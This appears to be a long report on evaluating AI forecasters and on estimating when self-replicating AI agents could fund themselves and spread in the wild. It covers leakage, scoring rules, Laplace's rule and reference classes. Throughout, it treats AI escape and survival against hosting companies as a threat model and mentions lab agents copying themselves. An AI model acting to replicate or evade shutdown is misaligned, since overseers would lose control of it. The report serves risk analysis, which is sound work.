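Leakage occurs when a forecaster sees information from after the forecast date. This can happen even when a search engine is restricted to old pages, because websites update articles without changing the date and often show recent headlines beside them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to January to September 2024. The search returned a page that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October.

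The ranking of search results can also reveal later events, even when the pages themselves are old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. An AI asked to forecast from 2018 might conclude that the institute was about to be in the news. Deleting articles that mention later events does not solve this, so the researchers suggest using older search software or a fixed archive.

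The model may also know the outcome from its training. Developers publish a date after which a model supposedly knows nothing, but they mean it as a rough guide for users. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November. The model might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October, but the example shows why it is not safe to rely on the stated cutoff.

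A live test avoids both kinds of leakage. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows the answers to ForecastBench's questions when the models make their forecasts, so no training data can contain them.

#### Questions chosen because they resolved

When a test contains only questions that have already resolved, a model that knows the test's date can answer some of them without forecasting. For example, a test assembled in December 2026 might ask whether an AI will replicate onto 50 devices before 2030. The answer must be Yes, because the question cannot resolve as No until January 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

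Tests with questions generated from old news have a related bias, since newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not. One such test included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak programs could exceed 80% accuracy on that test's yes-or-no questions by using clues in the questions themselves.

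In a live test, researchers fix the questions before anyone knows the outcomes, so the wording contains no such clues. Live scores can still be biased, because researchers can score only the questions that have resolved so far. Until 2030, the question about a human on Mars can count toward ForecastBench's scores only if it resolves Yes. If a system is too confident about distant events, its score might not drop for years.

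#### Copying the crowd

Many questions used to test AI forecasters come from public platforms, where people may have been forecasting the answers for months. An AI can get those forecasts from its training data or through search. If it repeats them, it will seem to match human accuracy, but it may have no forecasting ability of its own.

Live testing alone does not prevent this, as GPT-4.5's results on ForecastBench show. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts, so bots cannot copy their direct opponents, but some of the questions also appeared on its main site, where a bot might have found other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it. Dominus's comparison with the market price does roughly this.

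#### Winning by a lucky bet

Outcomes in the same period are often connected. In September 2024, for example, the coming presidential election was going to affect dozens of questions about American policy in 2025. A forecaster that recklessly assumed a particular winner would have had about an even chance of beating, on all those questions at once, a careful forecaster that averaged over both possible winners.

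Live tests have the same problem. A system that assumes fast progress would do very well on questions about AI in a year like 2026 and badly in a year when progress stalls. Good results over several separate periods are better evidence of skill than first place in one.

### What carries over to self-replication

Systems that do well in live tests can clearly find and combine information, which forecasting self-replication also requires. But most questions in these tests resolve soon, have long records to draw on and resemble other questions.

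#### Long horizons

The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and all the questions in the spring tournament resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions about more distant dates, but their results take longer to come in. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026, according to Dominus's figures. The unresolved questions probably include most of the long-range ones.

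Systems that do well over a few months may rely on rules that fail over several years. In the spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as No, so the instruction to favour the status quo was good advice. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, it has about an 8% chance of happening within four months, and a forecaster who says "probably not" will do well. Over three years, the chance rises to just over 50%.

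People's forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, summarised by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But 300 days is less than a third of the time left on the 50-device question.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, believes that people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. He adds that good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. Alexander mentions a study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but its forecasters were human.

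#### Questions about technology and AI

A high overall score may be weak evidence of how well a system forecasts technology. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which only 259, or 4%, were about science and technology. More than half were about security and defence, and almost all of those came from a single database of armed conflicts. A system could therefore rank highly because it is good at extrapolating the number of riots in a country.

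Metaculus draws its questions from a wider range of subjects. But the 99 questions that the Pros shared with the bots in spring 2026 came from 17 categories. If they were spread evenly, about six would be about AI, which is far too few to compare the bots with the Pros on that subject.

AI forecasters may also lose some of their advantage on questions about self-replication. Telling the Future argues that their greatest strength is supporting almost every part of a forecast with historical frequencies, where a person would have to rely on judgment. No AI has yet spread in the wild, so there is no frequency to look up. The same author says that AI agents are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning, which a search for precedents cannot correct if none exist.

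#### Rare outcomes

An average Brier score is insensitive to large relative errors on unlikely events. If the true chance of an event is 2% and a forecaster says 10%, the error adds only (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064 to the expected score. That is less than a third of the gap between GPT-4.5's score and the superforecasters' in October 2025. A system could overestimate the chance of every such event fivefold and still rank near the top if it did well on questions with less certain outcomes.

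Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a set of 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance of happening and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the rest has an average score of 0.125. One who knows only how often the rare events happen, but does moderately well on the rest, gets a better score of about 0.10.

Mistakes in resolving questions also matter more for rare events. Suppose each event has a 1% chance of happening and judges resolve 3% of questions wrongly. About 4% of the questions will then resolve as Yes, most of them in error, and a forecaster who says 4% will score better than one who correctly says 1%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI with a search tool resolves the questions. Adjusting a system to do well on such questions could therefore teach it to overestimate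 the chance of rare events.

Dominus provides some evidence that, on ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters did better on average relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference between these two groups of questions was 0.035 Brier points for all entries and 0.013 for the 90 strongest. Half of the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But a question priced at 3% may be about something that happens every year in some country, which is quite different from an unprecedented event.

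#### Conditional forecasts

A forecast built from steps, like the earlier example for 50 devices, needs conditional probabilities, such as the chance that copies survive if someone releases them. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers who spoke to Alexander expected performance on conditional questions to improve gradually and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

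An AI's estimates for the separate steps may therefore be less accurate than its forecasts on ordinary questions. Multiplying the estimates would compound any error they share. If the AI gives each of four steps an 80% chance when the correct figure is 70%, its overall estimate will be 41% instead of 24%.

#### Do AI forecasters underestimate AI progress?

The evidence that AI systems underestimate AI progress is suggestive but thin. Alexander writes that both the best people and the best AI systems have done so every year. As an example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would, by the end of the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. He does not score the AI systems separately.

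The evidence about human forecasters is firmer. The Forecasting Research Institute scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI forecaster could easily make the same error, because it learns from what people write and is often given their forecasts. The usual instruction to favour the status quo would also bias it towards underestimating progress.

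Some researchers Alexander consulted doubt that there is a real bias. If forecasters give 5% to each of ten independent breakthroughs, there is a 40% chance that at least one happens, so a single surprise is weak evidence of bias. Several surprises are stronger evidence, but less so if the same burst of progress caused them all. On this view, forecasters had one piece of bad luck between 2022 and 2026 and should not expect it to continue. Others think the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts slightly, is unsuited to a field that changes this quickly.

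If the bias is real, an AI's forecast of when models will be able to replicate is more likely to be too late than too early. As with human forecasts, this is much weaker evidence about their spread in the wild. Telling the AI to assume fast progress does not seem to correct the bias. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that an AI given this instruction raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences. Faster progress could affect self-replication in opposite ways, since better models would make copying easier but could also help hosting companies find the copies and shut them down.

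## Judging calibration when the event has never happened

Nobody can test the calibration of forecasts that AI will spread in the wild, because as far as anyone knows it has never done so. The 50-device question will eventually resolve, but a single outcome is weak evidence about whose probability was right.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose forecaster A gives the event a 40% chance and forecaster B gives it 10%. If it happens, the result favours A by 4 to 1, because A gave it four times the probability that B did. If it doesn't happen, the result favours B by only 1.5 to 1, because B gave that outcome 90% and A gave it 60%. A reader who at first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would be 80% confident in A's if the event happened, but only 60% confident in B's if it didn't.

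How many questions a test of calibration needs depends on the size of the error. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on a series of questions where the true chance is 10%. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching her error needs about

((1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9)) / (0.2 − 0.1))² ≈ 107 questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to events that actually happen 10% of the time. In 107 questions, about 21 events would happen if she were well calibrated, but about 11 do. Rarer events require far more questions, and it takes about 1,280 to tell a stated 2% from a true 1%.

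These figures assume that the questions are independent, but most questions about self-replication depend on the same few things, such as the pace of AI progress. If the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, the questions carry roughly as much information about a frequency as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 107 questions carry about as much information as five independent ones. Writing a hundred more questions on self-replication would therefore not make forecasts of it testable.

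### Laplace's rule

A forecaster still needs a number to start from. The observed frequency of AI replication in the wild is zero, but a forecast of 0% would mean that it cannot happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next year is

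1/(*n* + 2).

This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

At the end of 2025, a forecaster who counted from 2023, when METR published its first tests of agents, had three years in which no AI system had funded and replicated itself. Laplace's rule of succession then gave a 20% chance for 2026. A forecaster who counted from 1950, when Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence, had 76 such years and got 1.3%. The rule does not determine which starting year to use. The case for 2023 is that no earlier software could have done it, so the years before were not really trials.

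The answer also depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have both seen a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil correct for this by dividing time ever more finely. After a time *T* without the event, the chance that it happens within a further time *t* is then *t*/(*T* + *t*), so both seismologists get 50%.

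The table applies the formula to spread in the wild during 2027 to 2029, assuming that 2026 ends without it.

| Counting starts | Time without the event | Chance in 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 77 years | 4% |
| 2023 | 4 years | 43% |
| June 2026, after Palisade published its working copies | 7 months | 84% |

The last row uses the most defensible start date for when replication became feasible, but its 84% is the least believable result. A seven-month record provides little evidence, so the 84% comes almost entirely from the imaginary success built into the formula. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version is as aggressive as Laplace's and performs worst when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

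Laplace's rule has two more faults here. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rule assumes a constant chance, whereas improving technology should make an AI milestone more likely each year. The rule also implies that the event is certain to happen eventually, because the probability it gives to an unbroken run of years without the event shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative from 1932 that gives some probability to a pattern holding forever.

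Allowing for the possibility that the event never happens can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts half her starting probability on "never" and applies Laplace's rule to the other half. After four years without the event, her probability of "never" rises to 83%, and her chance for the next year is just under 3%, compared with 17% under the plain rule. That conclusion is too strong, because agents were mostly too weak to try during those four years.

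*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) applies the rule to 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures. Using only the age of each conjecture, the rule predicted with 90% confidence that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of them within three years and 11 to 24 within five. But a commenter on the post expected the solution rates of different conjectures to be correlated, which would make the experiment closer to one independent observation than to 206. Another doubted that the rule's success in mathematics would show much about how it performs in other fields.

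### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building it in their first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought this absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. He kept the idea of counting failed trials but made four assumptions explicit:

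- when counting starts;
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year, a researcher's year of work or a given increase in computing;
- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial;
- the number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). If the probability starts at 1/100 and 50 trials fail, it falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with 0.1, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds 1/150 the most reasonable of these, since 50 failures are not very surprising if each trial has a 1% chance of success. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next *t* trials is *t*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *t*). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

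The next table gives the chance of spread in the wild from 2027 to 2029, counting each year as one trial and adding one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1950 | Counting from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 3.7% | 38% |
| 1/10 | 3.4% | 19% |
| 1/30 | 2.8% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The start date changes the answer tenfold in the top row but hardly matters in the bottom one, because someone who expected a long wait from the beginning learns little from a few more years without the event. Davidson likewise found that the first-trial probability affected his results more than any other input. Forecasters have to get that probability from another source, because the record of years without the event doesn't contain it.

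The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' years of work and 15% when he counted growth in computing. He expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow quickly, so each coming year would contain more trials. His overall estimate was 8%, but he found values from 1% to 18% plausible.

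#### Objections to the method

Davidson lists several weaknesses in the method. It assumes a constant chance of success on every trial. Its inputs are judgments too rough to reflect a small change in the milestone's definition, so it would probably give the same answer for 10 devices as for 50. It also leaves out all evidence about how close the technology is. He thought this made his near-term estimates for AGI too high, since the AI systems of 2021 were far from general intelligence. For self-replication, the omission probably makes the estimates too low, because agents have already made working copies of themselves in laboratories. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be updated, and a forecaster who uses only the table above ignores most of the evidence.

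One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, called the approach "useless" and denied that "first trial" has a clear meaning or a sensible probability. This goes too far for AGI, which a research field has been trying to build since 1956, but it is a serious objection for replication in the wild. A year without replication is a failed trial only if somebody tried, or if an agent had a real chance to escape. If nobody released a capable agent between 2023 and 2026, those years are evidence about how often people try, but not about whether the copies would survive.

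### Choosing a reference class

Davidson took his first-trial probabilities from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble the event. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he also made a more conservative estimate to allow for failed projects.

At least three classes could apply to spread in the wild, and they lead to very different starting points.

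Halstead and Righetti found that individual hackers regularly released large computer worms between 1998 and 2005. If an event has happened *S* times in a fixed period *T*, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a chance of (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1) that it does not happen in the next *t* years. Assuming one worm a year, or eight in eight years, the chance of at least one more within three years is 94%. But an AI replicator needs far more computing power than an ordinary worm.

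**Predicted AI milestones.** Milestones of ability, such as a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, have often arrived sooner than forecasters expected, but attacks have not. Three of the platform questions described earlier were about attacks or malware using language models, with deadlines before 2025, and none of the events happened in time. If each question counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the event in the next such question will happen by its deadline. However, the three questions are so similar that they are closer to one trial than to three.

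Davidson puts the yearly chance of first achieving an ambitious technology at between 1/300 and 1/50. Counting from 2023, those estimates give a 1% to 5% chance that self-replicating AI will spread in the wild during 2027 to 2029. But his examples took whole fields of science decades, and a single criminal with an open-weight model might be enough to start a replicator.

A range from 1% to 94% is not unusual for this method. Freitas-Groff (2023) combined and interpreted reference classes in different ways to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, and the estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

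Davidson advises weighting each class by its relevance. With weights of 20% on worms, 40% on predicted attacks and 40% on technological firsts (assuming a 3% rate for the last), the average is 28%. Halving the weight on worms and splitting the difference equally between the other two classes lowers it to 20%. Worms contribute the most to the average despite having the smallest weight, so most of the argument should be about them.

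It makes more sense to use each reference class only for the step of the worked example it resembles, such as computer worms for the chance of a release and capability milestones for the chance that a capable system exists. Disagreement between the classes then matters much less, because none of them has to represent the whole event.

### Scoring forecasters on nearer milestones

Judges can score forecasters before 2030 on earlier milestones, such as an AI system copying itself onto a machine with ordinary security. Suppose forecaster A gives that an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and forecaster B gives it 30%. If it happens by then, the result favours A by 2.7 to 1.

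How much this should change our trust in A's 40% for spread in the wild depends on why A and B disagree. If B doubts that agents will be skilled enough, a successful copy is good evidence against B's view. If B expects hosting companies to shut the copies down within hours, a successful copy is almost irrelevant, and asking how long unwanted agents survive would be a better test. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". For self-replication, the milestones that are easiest to score are about capability, where forecasters already largely agree. Survival against real defenders is much harder to test, because a realistic test would involve releasing a replicator.

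### Scoring a distribution over dates

A forecaster who gives a probability for every possible date can receive a single score for all of them. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*,

where *F*(*t*) is her probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before it happens and 1 afterwards. At each moment, the squared gap is the Brier score for a question with that deadline. The CRPS adds up these scores over all deadlines, and lower is better. Unlike a score based only on the median date, it penalises a forecaster for being too sure.

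The next table uses one deadline a year as an approximation.

| Deadline (end of year) | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5% |
| 2028 | 40% | 10% |
| 2029 | 55% | 15% |
| 2030 | 65% | 20% |
| 2031 | 70% | 25% |
| **Score if the event happens in 2029** | 0.62 | 1.94 |
| **Score if it has not happened by the end of 2031** | 1.42 | 0.14 |

Judges can compute a score before the event happens. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, adding up the first two rows gives A 0.20 and B 0.01. But until the event happens, this running score always favours whoever gave it the lowest probabilities. Someone who says "never" would lead every year and then do worst of all if it happened. A running score is therefore a poor basis for ranking forecasters, although it does show how much probability each has put on an early date.

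All five rows also concern the same event, so they are not five separate tests. If the event happens in 2029, that settles the last three rows together. Scoring every row makes fuller use of the result, but the judges still have only one outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that an event will never happen, and then it happens. Her probability that it would happen by any given date is at most 70%, so each year after the event adds at least 0.3², or 0.09, to her score. The score would grow without limit, so judges have to fix a final date in advance. A later date increases the penalty for the probability she gave to "never".

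### Coherence tests

Some forecasting mistakes can be found before any event occurs. A forecaster is inconsistent if she gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, or an easier milestone a lower probability than a harder one. Suppose she gives replication onto at least ten devices a 12% chance and onto at least 50 devices a 15% chance, under otherwise identical rules. A trader could buy a contract from her for 12 cents that pays a dollar if the agent reaches ten devices, and sell her one for 15 cents that pays a dollar if it reaches 50. The trader keeps the three-cent difference whatever happens, because if the agent reaches 50 devices, both contracts pay and the payments cancel. If it reaches between ten and 49, only the trader's contract pays, and the trader gains another dollar.

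This test works only when one event logically includes the other. An agent could spread in the wild without ever having passed a published test of copying itself to another machine in a laboratory. A forecaster can therefore coherently give the laboratory question the lower probability, even though it seems the weaker milestone, especially if the question requires a named institute to publish a report.

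In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether such contradictions indicate poor accuracy. They gave AI forecasters sets of logically linked questions and applied ten checks, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it, then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that resolved in summer 2024.

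| Check | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) × P(Y if X) equals P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no more likely than one it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Of the three checks, the one on conditional probabilities was by far the best guide to accuracy. A forecaster can apply it to the worked example for 50 devices, which gave a 90% chance that a capable system exists and, if one does, a 28% chance of everything else the event requires. Together these imply about a 25% chance of the whole event. If she says 40% when asked about the whole event directly, at least one of her three numbers is wrong. The third check, which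 covers later deadlines and weaker milestones, was a much poorer guide.

Contradictions were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the platform questions and the check on implied events for 27%. Newer models may do better.

A forecast can pass the checks and still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of them. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, and the forecasts became more consistent on the checks it targeted but not reliably more accurate. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may also arise because better models are better at both. The team published 3,000 sets of linked questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can already test forecasters for consistency over longer periods but will have to wait to compare it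 with accuracy. For people forecasting self-replication, the checks are most useful for finding mistakes, since forecasts of 1%, 2% and 3% for three successive deadlines are as coherent as forecasts of 40%, 60% and 80%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Judges can score a forecaster without waiting for an outcome by measuring how well she predicts the forecasts of other skilled people. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report what they find, each person's best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to agree without talking to each other.

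Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. The first group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, and the second could win them for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, winners were chosen at random. The median error (lower is better) was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third, so predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting the outcome. When the researchers scored whole probability distributions, the second group did slightly worse than the first (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the third.

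This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that it would work for self-replication. The superforecasters in the experiment expected judges to score them against real outcomes, so the second group was predicting forecasts that were tied to those outcomes. If two groups predict each other's forecasts on a question that may never resolve, neither group's forecasts have that tie, and the scoring doesn't penalize a mistake they share. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded anyone who predicted their low forecasts.

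Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail:

- A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased may copy the bias.
- Someone with private information may ignore it because the other group doesn't have it.
- Everyone may settle on an answer that takes no effort.
- Friends in different groups may agree on their answers.

Large teams have been proposed as a solution to the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But some of the most useful facts about self-replication, such as how quickly a hosting company notices a rogue customer, may be known to only a few employees. An outside team of any size could miss them, and an employee who took part would lose points for using what she knew.

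### Conditional questions

A forecaster can also commit in advance to how new evidence would change her estimate. Suppose she gives a 24% chance that AI systems will spread in the wild before 2030. The table shows how two pieces of evidence might change that estimate.

| Possible evidence by mid-2027 | Chance of seeing it | Her estimate if it appears | Her estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
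| A small open-weight model passes Anthropic's eight-device test | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| A published study finds that hosts remove most unwanted agents within a day | 40% | 9% | 34% |

Each row has to average out to her present estimate of 24%, or she is contradicting herself. The first row gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24%, and the second also gives 24%.

The table also shows which evidence would be more useful to collect. If the chance of seeing the evidence is *q* and the two estimates differ by *d*, learning whether it appears improves her expected Brier score by *q*(1 − *q*)*d*². By her numbers, the improvement is 0.005 for the test of small models and 0.015 for the study of hosts, nearly three times as much.

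By mid-2027, anyone will be able to check whether the forecaster changed her estimate as she said she would. If the small model passes and she stays at 24% instead of moving to 30%, she needs to explain why. This makes her accountable for her reasoning, but it doesn't show that 30% was the right estimate.

Conditional forecasts do not measure cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate even if she is sure masks save lives. Similarly, a law requiring hosts to verify their customers is more likely to pass if agents are already spreading. A forecaster could reasonably give a higher chance of spread if the law passes, and a legislator would be wrong to take that as evidence against the law.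 Karger and colleagues would estimate the law's effect by asking what would happen if it took effect immediately and nothing else changed.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A forecast of harm can change the outcome. Suppose AI systems have a 40% chance of spreading in the wild if nobody acts and a 10% chance if hosting companies tighten their checks. Suppose also that a published warning persuades the companies to do so. If no system then spreads, the warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have been correct and useful.

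Forecasters can help judges account for new defences by giving one probability with them and one without. Judges can then compare only the forecasts that match what the companies did. Suppose forecaster A gives a 40% chance that AI systems will fund and replicate themselves without new defences and a 10% chance with them, while forecaster B gives 10% and 5%. If companies add the defences and the event doesn't happen, the result favours B by 0.95 to 0.90, which is almost no evidence either way. Judges who ignored the defences would favour B by 0.90 to 0.60, or 1.5 to 1.

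A forecaster who publishes a single probability has to allow for its effect on the outcome. Suppose the chance of the event is 40% if she publishes nothing, and each ten percentage points in her forecast prompts enough defence to lower that chance by five percentage points. Publishing 40% would reduce the chance to 20%, and publishing 20% would reduce it to 30%. The only forecast that would still be correct after people responded to it is about 27%, the solution to *x* = 0.4 − 0.5*x*.

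A well-publicised warning might also make replication more likely by giving somebody the idea. In a prediction market on replication, a trader who holds "Yes" shares could profit by releasing a self-replicating agent.

### Events that nobody sees

A question resolves as No if the event happens but nobody reports it. The worked example gave a 32% chance of spread onto 50 devices and an 80% chance of a timely report if that happened. If the deadline passes without a report, there is still an 8% chance that the spread happened. If the chance of a report were only 50%, this would rise to 19%.

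Missed events distort the scoring as well. Over many such questions, a forecaster who correctly gives the events a 32% chance would see only 25% resolve as Yes, and would seem to overestimate the risk. If she adjusted her forecasts to fit that record, she would be predicting reports instead of events. Laplace's rule has the same weakness, because the years it counts as empty are years in which nobody reported an event.

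Question writers can reduce the problem by setting a later deadline for reports than for the event itself. For example, a question could cover spread that happens before 2030 but accept reports until 2032. Forecasters would then have to wait two more years for their scores.

### Whether precise probabilities mislead

Some critics conclude that nobody should put numbers on events like these. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI use "pseudo-quantification" to make speculation look rigorous. Readers may mistake a number for a measurement and not see how much of it is guesswork. The product in the worked example, 0.252, has three digits even though one of its factors was "mostly a guess". Reference classes do not settle the probability either, if they can support anything from 1% to 94%.

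Defenders of such forecasts reply that people who refuse to give numbers still have to act, and their decisions imply a probability. A government that does nothing about rogue agents is treating the risk as small, and deep uncertainty doesn't justify that any more than it justifies alarm. Words also hide disagreement, because two people can both call an event "possible" when one means 2% and the other means 40%. Once they give numbers for each step, they can see whether they disagree about agents, attackers or defenders.

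The critics are right that nobody can show a figure such as 25% to be calibrated, but their case is weaker for self-replication than for extinction, because laboratory tests and malware records provide evidence about some of the steps. Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a defence costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage, it is worth buying when the chance of that damage is above 1%. In the worked example, even setting every factor to its low value gave 4%, so anyone who accepts those ranges can act without knowing whether the right figure is 10% or 40%. If the defence cost $200 million, the threshold would be 20%, which is inside the simulation's range of 8% to 40%, and a forecaster who reported only "25%" would hide the real possibility that the defence is not worth buying.

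## Using an AI research assistant to make the forecast

Someone forecasting when AI systems could fund and replicate themselves can ask an AI research assistant for help. These agents search the web, write a report with citations, and give a probability if asked. They save a lot of time, but trials have had mixed results on whether they make people's forecasts more accurate.

### Trials of people forecasting with AI

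*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people forecast six numbers more than five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was instructed not to forecast.

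Forecasters who used the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and those who used the deliberately biased one made errors 28% smaller. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two assistants. The biased assistant's result was surprising because its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its figure for arrivals by sea was nearly six times the true number. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through numbers and uncertainties with a capable model may help people even when its advice is poor.

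Another possible explanation is that some people misread one question and forecast the price of a Bitcoin instead of the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of computing speed. Users of the biased assistant gave much higher answers to that question, which were closer to the truth. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one. However, the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data. Every participant also had some AI model to talk to, so the trial can't show whether AI help is better than none.

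A later experiment was much less encouraging. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half of them then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half consulted each other. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and overconfident and made worse forecasts, while the other group became more cautious and improved its forecasts.

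All these forecasts concerned a single share, and the optimists might have looked like the better forecasters in a period when its price jumped. But the optimism fits other evidence. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend recent trends in share prices too far and give ranges that are too narrow. An assistant could make the same mistake with a steep rise in replication success rates.

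*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study on 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The 77 participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, but each person made their own forecasts. Ming then sorted those with a model into three groups by how they used it.

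| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |

The last group would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. But two of the groups had only nine people each, and because participants worked in teams, each group's forecasts may come from only a few separate discussions. The nine who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well however they used it. Ming calls the findings preliminary and plans a larger trial.

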